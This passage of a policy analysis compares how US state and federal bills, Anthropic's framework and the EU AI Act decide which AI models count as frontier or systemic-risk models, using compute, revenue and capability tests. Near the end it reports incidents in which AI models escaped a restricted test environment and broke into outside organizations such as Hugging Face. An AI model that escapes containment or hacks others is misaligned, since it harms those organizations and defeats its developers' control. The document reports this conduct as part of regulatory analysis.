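| Model | Order 14110, definition | Order 14110, interim rule | 2024 Senate bill | South Korea | EU guidelines | Diffusion rule |
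|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre chatbot, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| General model with expert hacking skill, 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Protein-design model, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only the definition in Executive Order 14110 covers the hacking model because the model is dangerous, but that definition would also have been the hardest to apply. The EU guidelines cover the hacking model too, but they would treat a harmless chatbot of the same size identically. Korea's rule and the diffusion rule exempt the mediocre chatbot, as a trigger that requires both compute and capability is supposed to, while the Senate bill still covers it.

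### What each kind of condition gains and loses

The effect of a combined trigger depends on which condition is added to compute. In the invented example of 40 dangerous and 1,000 harmless models, compute alone covers 30 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones. If the law also requires generality, and all 30 of those dangerous models but only 45 of the harmless ones are general-purpose, it wrongly covers 45 models instead of 50 and still misses 10 dangerous ones. If it instead requires a high score on the capability test, it wrongly covers 5 models and misses 13, as calculated earlier for the "both" trigger. Compared with compute alone, adding the test exempts 45 more harmless models but misses 3 more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is less than 15 times as bad as burdening a harmless one.

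Only a lower compute threshold can cover the 10 dangerous models with low compute. A good capability condition makes a lower threshold less burdensome by exempting many of the extra harmless models it would also cover. The American and Korean rules made the mistake of adding further conditions while keeping the threshold at 10^26, where there were few models to exempt.

A developer knows its model's purpose and type of output before training, so duties that depend on them can start on the first day. However, these conditions exempt the fewest language models. A test result separates weak models from strong ones much better, but it comes too late for duties such as giving notice of the training run or protecting the weights during training. Treating large models as covered until someone tests them avoids the delay, though harmless models are then subject to the duties until testing is finished.

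A legislature can also set different triggers for different duties. Notice and security requirements could depend on compute alone, since they cost little for a company that is spending $100 million on a training run and are useful only if they start early. Licensing and limits on release could apply only if the model also scores high on a test of dangerous skills. The developer of a large but weak model would then have to notify the government and keep the model secure, but would be exempt from the other duties once the test showed a low score.

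## Compute joined to company size in US laws and bills

Since 2025, most American laws and bills on frontier models have combined compute with money instead of capability. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above a FLOP threshold, and its revenue or spending then determines how heavy its duties are. Capability matters only afterwards, when a large developer tests its models under a safety framework it wrote itself. SB 1047 also had a money condition, but it was based on the cost of training a single model rather than the size of the whole company.

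### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, which Senator Wiener wrote after the veto of SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework includes the developer's own thresholds for deciding whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

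New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition. According to Maldonado, New York's March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act replaced the $100 million compute-cost condition and the distillation branch with California's wording, and Illinois's SB 315 matches it. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Because the definitions match, a company that operates in all three states needs to work out its status only once. But none of the three laws covers a small model distilled from a frontier model for $5 million.

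California officials must reassess SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025 and listed the bill's compute threshold among the things to develop further.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (House of Representatives, 2026). It has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue condition for large developers as the state laws. It differs from them in the lowest tier, where a company is a frontier developer only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Maldonado nevertheless describes the draft as matching the state laws.

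That condition exempts some developers of very large models, because an AI lab can raise billions of dollars from investors and train such a model before it sells anything. In California, such a lab has to publish a report when it releases the model. Under the June draft, it would have no duties as a frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $50 million.

The draft was also unclear about companies that modify other developers' models. Its compute count included the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. A company with $60 million in revenue that lightly fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might therefore have counted as having trained a frontier model.

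### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

In July, Obernolte introduced a reworked version, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) described it in October as the main AI safety bill before Congress. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill applies to any company, regardless of revenue, that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It is somewhat clearer than the June draft about fine-tuning because the developer must have trained the model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. This wording suggests that the threshold applies to the developer's own compute, although the count still includes the original training run.

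Revenue and spending then place the developer in one of three tiers. Both figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months, and the developer recalculates them on the first day of each month. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Size condition over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
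| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

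The spending condition makes the middle tier narrower in one respect than California's large developer category. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $500 million on AI over three years is a large developer in California but would be in the lowest tier under the FRONTIER Act. According to the House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill's clause overriding state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If the bill became law, the company would probably no longer have to keep a safety framework.

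### Capability thresholds that developers choose

A large developer must identify in its framework the "risk thresholds" it uses to assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must test each of its frontier models against those thresholds and review the results before deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

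Two large developers could therefore set very different thresholds for the same skill. One might take extra precautions once a model can break into an ordinary company network, and the other only once it can break into a power grid. Although the second developer's framework is laxer, both would pass the annual audit if they followed their own frameworks, because the auditor checks only for compliance.

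The bill has two remedies for lax thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Very large developers would also need a verification organization to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's license if models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. For middle-tier developers, protection against lax thresholds would therefore depend mostly on how strict the minimum requirements are.

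The verification organization assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and does not apply a capability threshold of its own. A very capable model can therefore pass if it is useful and well protected. This test accounts for safeguards, which a capability score alone does not, but two competent reviewers could weigh the same benefits and risks differently.

Developers in the lowest tier need no framework. Their release reports must describe any risk assessments done under a framework, so a developer without one may have nothing to describe. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible. But officials might not learn that a small developer's model is dangerous until an incident, since no outside reviewer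 would be examining it.

The bill does not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever the results of this testing. Even a very large developer has to include only its frontier models in its framework, so it could leave out a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Coverage thresholds that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review them and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

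The standard for setting the thresholds is broader than the power to change them, because the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, since it lets more developers train harmless models above 10^26 FLOP. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

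At sixfold progress a year, developers would need less than five months to match a dangerous 2 × 10^26 FLOP model without crossing the threshold. The Under Secretary could report this at the first two-year review but could not act on it, so Congress would have to pass another law.

False positives are easier to correct. If more than 200 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, as Epoch AI projects, and most are harmless, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to exempt many of them. But this would also exempt any dangerous models between the old threshold and the new one. The bill does not say whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

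A one-way power gives companies confidence that an agency will not extend the law to them after they have planned a training run, and it keeps Congress in control of how many businesses the agency regulates. But the size conditions already protect small companies from the bill's heavier duties, so a power to lower the compute threshold would mostly affect companies that can afford to comply. Congress could also limit that power, for example by letting the agency lower the threshold no further than 10^25 FLOP, and only for developers in the upper two tiers.

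The preemption clause makes the one-way power more serious because it may stop states from covering some of the efficient models that the federal threshold misses. The clause bars new state duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification and incident reporting for frontier AI. A state could argue that it may still apply such duties to models below 10^26 FLOP because these are not "frontier" models under federal law. A developer would probably sue anyway, and the state might have to defend its law for years.

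### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) recommends a lower compute threshold. It would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires companies to meet both a revenue and a spending condition.

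| Text | Compute threshold | Money condition for any duties | Money condition for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Over $500 million revenue in a year |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue in a year | Over $500 million revenue in a year |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | None | Revenue and AI spending, each over three years |
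| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending in a year | Same |

In Anthropic's version, the financial threshold largely determines which companies are covered. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $10 million at 2024 prices, so a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford one and will probably cross the compute threshold if it trains large models at all. Unlike the other texts, the framework does not require the models to be general-purpose. Read literally, it could cover a driverless-car company with a big research budget and a large driving model.

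The lower threshold is better suited to efficient models, since it would cover one like the earlier example of an 8 × 10^25 FLOP hacking model if a big company built it. Under the framework, covered developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models they offer to the public, apparently including those below 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to cover distilled models, which often come from the same companies that train the largest models.

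Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may eventually need less compute and suggested that a capability threshold may make sense "over time", but it did not propose a test or score for one. In the meantime, an agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. The framework does not limit the review to raising them.

### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it on Capitol Hill. Politico published the text on October 16. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected to the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He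 wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

Whether Sacks is right depends mainly on whether the draft has a financial condition. Cimino's description suggests that the draft keeps the framework's condition, but does not confirm it. If it does, a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model above 10^25 FLOP without being subject to the law. Sacks's word "eventually" would still be partly justified, because the framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. If the draft relies on compute alone, Sacks's objection is strong, because Epoch AI had already counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP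 by mid-2025.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended size exemptions in August, in an earlier argument over whether the company's proposals would entrench large AI firms. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said Anthropic tries hard to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a revenue or spending threshold. The choice of 10^25 FLOP also does not look especially self-serving, since a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted most of Anthropic's own 2026 models.

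Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint from Sacks, that the draft asked too little of the companies it covered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department also could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

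The advocates also objected to how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model. According to Stanciuc, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim added that the court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. Capability evidence could therefore lead to a ban only after a covered developer had built the model and Commerce had won in court.

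Anthropic soon promised to revise the preemption wording, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He also said it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which the company had taken from California law. Neither change concerns the compute threshold. On December 7, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reported that Amodei admitted the company should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its preemption was too broad. He said Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states.

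### Errors that a money condition makes

A company's revenue and spending show whether it can afford an audit, but they are weak evidence of whether its model is dangerous. The table shows how the laws and bills would apply to four hypothetical developers.

- The first is a lab with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has trained a dangerous model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- The second is a retailer with $30 billion in annual revenue, none of it from AI. It has spent $400 million on AI in three years and trained a weak chatbot with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
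- The third is a leading AI company that has trained models above 10^26 FLOP but built its best hacking model with 8 × 10^25.
- The fourth is a small company that built an equally dangerous hacking model with the same compute. It earns $100 million a year and spends $200 million on research.

| Model | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-revenue lab's dangerous model | Lighter duties | None | Lighter duties | Full duties |
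| Retailer's weak chatbot | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | None |
| Leading company's hacking model | None | None | None | Full duties |
| Small company's hacking model | None | None | None | None |

A good capability test would cover the three dangerous models and exempt the retailer's chatbot. Spending seems to work better than total revenue as a money condition, because a lab with no revenue yet can still meet it and the retailer's sales of clothes and groceries don't count toward it. Anthropic's framework does best here, partly because a developer can meet its money condition through spending alone and partly because its compute threshold is lower. It still misses the small company's model, and lowering the compute threshold further would not help, because that company meets neither the revenue nor the spending condition.

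Revenue also lags behind capability. Under the state laws, a start-up that grows from $100 million in revenue in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation would reflect that growth sooner, but a company that spent heavily could stay in the lowest tier for as long as it sold nothing.

In the invented example of 40 dangerous and 1,000 harmless models, the compute threshold covers 30 dangerous models and 50 harmless ones. Suppose large companies made 24 of those 30 and 30 of those 50. A law that covered only large companies' models above the threshold would miss 16 dangerous models and wrongly cover 30 harmless ones. With the capability test in place of company size, the law would miss 13 and wrongly cover 5. Compared with compute alone, the size condition exempts 20 harmless models but misses 6 more dangerous ones.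 That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than about 3.3 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. For the capability test, the limit was 15 times.

This comparison makes the size condition look slightly worse than it is. Small developers above the compute threshold still have some duties under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, so their models are still partly covered. The false positives also affect companies that can more easily handle the extra duties.

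### Whether Congress should define the frontier by capability

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to stop relying on a fixed FLOP figure. She argues that 10^26 has no strong technical basis, since the Biden administration chose it before any model on the market had crossed it. She would have Congress direct CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to develop a definition in consultation with industry, base it on capabilities relevant to the risks that these laws address, and update it regularly. Models with the same dangerous skills would then face the same rules, regardless of who trained them or how efficiently.

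The proposal would correct errors in both directions, unlike the FRONTIER Act's power over thresholds. The proposal's main weakness, as with any capability trigger, is timing. Duties that have to start before anyone can test the model would still need a different trigger, and a definition that changes often could change during a training run. Consultation would also give the largest developers a say in a definition that decides whether they and their competitors have extra duties.

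A rule based on compute and money is crude, but a company can tell from its training plan and accounts whether it is covered. Investors and auditors can check the same figures. A fixed rule also leaves officials less room to single out a company they dislike. Hashim attributed much of Anthropic's draft to the company's fear of a "capricious executive branch". The classified benchmark under the June executive order protects developers much less from being singled out.

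Congress could keep the predictable rule for most companies and use CAISI's definition only for those that meet a size condition. These companies have staff who can run the tests, and small developers would not have to follow a changing standard. CAISI could then extend the law to the leading company's hacking model, trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the small company's equally dangerous model would still be exempt unless the law also let officials designate individual models from developers of any size.

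## Compute as a presumption that capability evidence can rebut

The EU AI Act automatically classifies a general-purpose model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the European Commission may add models below the threshold to this category one at a time. Providers of models in the category must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

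### The wording of the Act

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model can qualify as having systemic risk in two ways. Point (a) applies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. Point (b) applies if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because that definition specifies no benchmark or score, Article 51(2) uses training compute as a substitute. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is "presumed to have high impact capabilities".

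The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the requirement or after it learns that the model will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them. The Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts.

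For a designation, the Commission has to consider seven criteria, which stand in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) training compute, or signs of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- (e) results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
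- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so a model need not score high on all of them. The Commission could therefore designate an efficient model that scores low on the first three, which mostly describe the size of the training effort. The last two let the Commission designate a model with a huge number of users even if it is not among the most capable.

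### The rule as logic

Let C mean that a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, R that the Commission has accepted a rebuttal, and D that it has designated the model. The Act then covers a general-purpose model when this is true:

D or (C and not R)

An "either" trigger would have no R, because high compute would be enough to cover a model whatever the provider proved. It would also cover a capable small model on its score alone, without a decision. A "both" trigger would have no D, because it could never cover a model below the compute threshold.

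| Model | If nobody acts | If someone proves how capable it is |
|---|---|---|
| High compute, high capability | Covered | Covered |
| High compute, low capability | Covered | Not covered |
| Low compute, high capability | Not covered | Covered |
| Low compute, low capability | Not covered | Not covered |

The middle column describes a trigger based on compute alone, and the right-hand column describes one based on capability alone. The Act starts with the compute trigger and moves toward the capability trigger as providers and officials produce evidence.

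Read by itself, point (a) of Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute and without a decision by the European Commission. A small developer whose model reached the top of the benchmarks might therefore have duties without knowing it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) reduce this problem. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, they tie the duty to notify to compute, or to heavy modification of a model that already qualifies. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. In practice, then, a small model becomes subject to these duties when the Commission designates it.

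### A large, capable model

The hacking model in the earlier example is trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the guidelines, its developer should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. Suppose the company commits its chips on February 1, 2027, for an 80-day run that starts on February 22. It then knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP and has until February 15, a week before training starts, to notify the Commission.

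The notification gives the compute estimate to two significant figures and the method used to calculate it, but it does not have to include a test result. If the company uses compute at a steady rate, the running total passes 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day. Under the guidelines, the duties start when the model meets the condition, but it is disputed whether they bind a developer before release.

If the company does not report the model, the Commission can designate it on finding out and fine the company. The duties apply from the day the model met the condition, so hiding a large model does not postpone them.

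### A large, weak model

To rebut the presumption, the retailer has to prove that its weak chatbot, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, does not match the most advanced models at the time of notification. This gets easier as the most advanced models improve, because the Commission does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. A chatbot as good as the best models of 2024 could plausibly rebut the presumption in 2027.

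The guidelines call for benchmark results, either actual or forecast from smaller runs. They strongly advise adding any other evidence that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, parameter count, data processing, training techniques, expected tools and context length (how much text it can handle at once). Safeguards do not count. Even if the retailer shows that its chatbot refuses every question about weapons, the Commission would treat the risk as present but managed.

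Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to submit its arguments with the notification, which is often due before training starts, so it may have to show that a model is weak before training it. Forecasts of particular skills are unreliable, as GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic showed. The Commission's guidelines accept forecasts, but they don't explain whether a provider can later add actual test scores to a claim that the Commission is still considering.

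The standard is also demanding. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The retailer's chatbot exceeds it twelvefold, so rebutting the presumption would take stronger evidence than for an equally weak model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This seems fair as a starting point, since heavy training usually produces a strong model, but it also places the heaviest burden on the developer that wasted the most compute.

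Before rejecting a claim, the Commission must send the retailer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for deciding. Filing a claim does not suspend the duties of a systemic-risk provider, so the retailer must meet all of them while it waits. If the Commission accepts the claim after six months, the retailer will have spent that time meeting duties for a model that should have been exempt.

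If the Commission accepts the retailer's argument, the duties end when the retailer learns of the decision. The retailer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if it adds reasoning training that makes the chatbot much stronger. The Commission can also reverse its decision if the evidence turns out to be misleading, or designate the chatbot later under Annex XIII.

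### A small, capable model

Suppose a start-up trains a reasoning model from scratch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model matches the best in the world. The start-up has no duty to notify, so someone else has to notice, who could be the scientific panel, a Commission official reading benchmark results, or an insider. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has launched a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

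The Commission then has to justify designating the model under Annex XIII. The start-up's parameter count, data and compute will all look modest, and it may have few users, so a designation would rest mostly on evaluations. The start-up has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission informs it of the decision, even if the model has been on sale for a year.

The start-up can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. If the Commission designates the model on March 1, 2027, the start-up can first ask on September 1. If the Commission refuses, the start-up must wait another six months. Each request needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The release of a better frontier model might count. A start-up that thinks the designation was wrong from the start would presumably have to go to court.

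Article 52 allows this reassessment only for designated models, not for models that were classified under the compute presumption and have since fallen behind the most advanced models. A provider that rightly accepted the classification in 2025 may therefore have no formal way to contest it in 2028.

### Models built from other models

An outside developer can also make a covered model by modifying one. The guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and if the original had systemic risk, they presume that the modified model does too. For an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

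The one-third threshold is probably too high. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI's o1 was much more capable than GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. An outside developer who did the same to an open-weight model would fall far below the threshold. The Commission could still treat that developer as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, but the developer would have no clear warning.

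Under the guidelines, any further development by the original provider after the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw, but they don't settle whether a small model distilled from a large one shares the large model's classification. If it does, the Act already covers many small models from large companies, and designation matters mainly for independent developers.

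### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which errors remain when nobody produces evidence. In the invented example of 40 dangerous and 1,000 harmless models, if no provider files a rebuttal and the Commission designates no models, the Act results in the same errors as a compute threshold alone, missing 10 dangerous models and wrongly covering 50 harmless ones.

Suppose instead that every provider of a large model with a low test score files a rebuttal, and the Commission accepts all the rebuttals. Suppose also that the Commission tests the 108 small models from the earlier "reason to expect" example, 8 of which are dangerous, and designates those with high scores. The test is as accurate as before.

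| What happens | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| No rebuttals or designations | 10 | 50 |
| Rebuttals only | 13 | 5 |
| Designations only | 2.8 | 60 |
| Rebuttals and designations | 5.8 | 15 |

The Act gives the same result as a "both" trigger if only rebuttals are used, and the same result as the limited "either" trigger if only designations are used. Together, the two procedures reduce both kinds of error compared with compute alone, but only if somebody carries them out. Under a stricter standard for rebuttals, the Act would still cover some of the 3 dangerous models that the test wrongly clears, but also more of the 45 harmless ones.

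Placing the burden of proof on providers of large models makes sense because they have the test results, the training records and the money to prepare a case. They also have a reason to make their models look weak, but the Commission can now check their claims. In August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

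Models below the threshold are harder to bring under the Act's duties, because the Commission has to find and test them, then defend its decision. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act is therefore likely to correct false positives more often than false negatives, because a company that wants to escape the duties will file a claim, but nobody in particular has to look for the models that the threshold missed.

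### Setting and updating the threshold

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six external studies on these questions in 2025. One proposed a way to identify high-impact capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) dealt with reach. The study by Erben and colleagues considered where to set the threshold and how to move it. The studies give their authors' views, not the Commission's.

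Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 were extremely uncertain, with a lowest bound of 25 models and a highest of 2,007. They were less worried about missing some models, because the Commission could still designate those models.

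That recommendation looks weaker now. Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but it would also move the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission for every model between 10^25 and 10^26. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, so the Commission would have had to investigate and designate some of the world's best models individually. Erben and colleagues did warn that developers might keep improving the same base models with cheap later training, which would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. They saw no sign of this at the time, although o1 already looked like an example of it.

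They saw better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold. They saw reasons to raise it if the regulator has too few staff or if society has learned to defend itself against a once-dangerous capability. As capabilities spread to smaller models, they suggested relying on other legal tools before lowering the threshold, because a lower one would cover many old models.

One method Erben and colleagues considered was to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25, so GPT-4.5 would have been presumed capable but GPT-4o would not. This would keep the list short, but developers could not plan around the threshold, a leading company could move it by disclosing a large run, and it would not account for gains in efficiency. Erben and colleagues favored continuous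 assessment by an expert body, with a formal review twice a year.

Two of their smaller proposals would help the rebuttal procedure. They suggested notifying in stages, when the developer allocates compute, after training, and when the model is final. A provider could then support its forecasts with actual scores. They also proposed investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They intended this to catch false reports, but it would also identify efficient models with accurately reported compute that the Commission should consider designating.

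Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Unlike the power in the FRONTIER Act, this one allows the Commission to either raise or lower the threshold. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators and amend the Annex XIII criteria. Maldonado says American law lacks both this flexibility and a moving definition like the one in Article 3(64).

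The power over benchmarks may be more useful. If the Commission attached a second presumption to a high score on a named public test, the start-up with the 5 × 10^24 FLOP model would have to notify the Commission and explain why its score was misleading. The Commission would no longer have to find such models itself. Developers could avoid running the test, so the Commission would also need to run it on models they had not submitted.

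### The record by December 2026

According to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the notification duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. No rebuttal, designation or qualified alert appears to be public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but no confirmed list seems to have appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many providers have notified the Commission, whether any has contested a model's classification, or how strictly the Commission applies the word "manifestly".

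Some indirect evidence suggests that the Commission has sorted providers into groups. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reported that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. Zhang Ying (2026) reported on the Chinese site Huxiu that there were more than 30 recipients and that the Commission had not published their names. The AI Office must have had a working list to decide who got the extra questions, and notifications are the most likely source.

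According to Maldonado, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP at the end of August, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. The consolidated text of July 27 shows that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package that amended other parts of the AI Act, did not amend Article 52.

On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online services (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That decision applies to the service and does not classify the models behind it.

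The first hard case depends on whether the models had reached the market, not on their compute or capability. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organizations. Zhang explained that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarized a New York Times report that called this a murky area for enforcement.

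The Act and the guidelines give the Commission's position some support. Article 52 provides for notice before training ends, and the guidelines count pre-training as the start of a model's lifecycle and require risk assessment throughout. They also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells. But a model that a company is only testing, and may never release, could pass 10^25 FLOP, match the best models in the world and still fall outside the Act.

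## Testing models above a compute floor and scaling duties to the results

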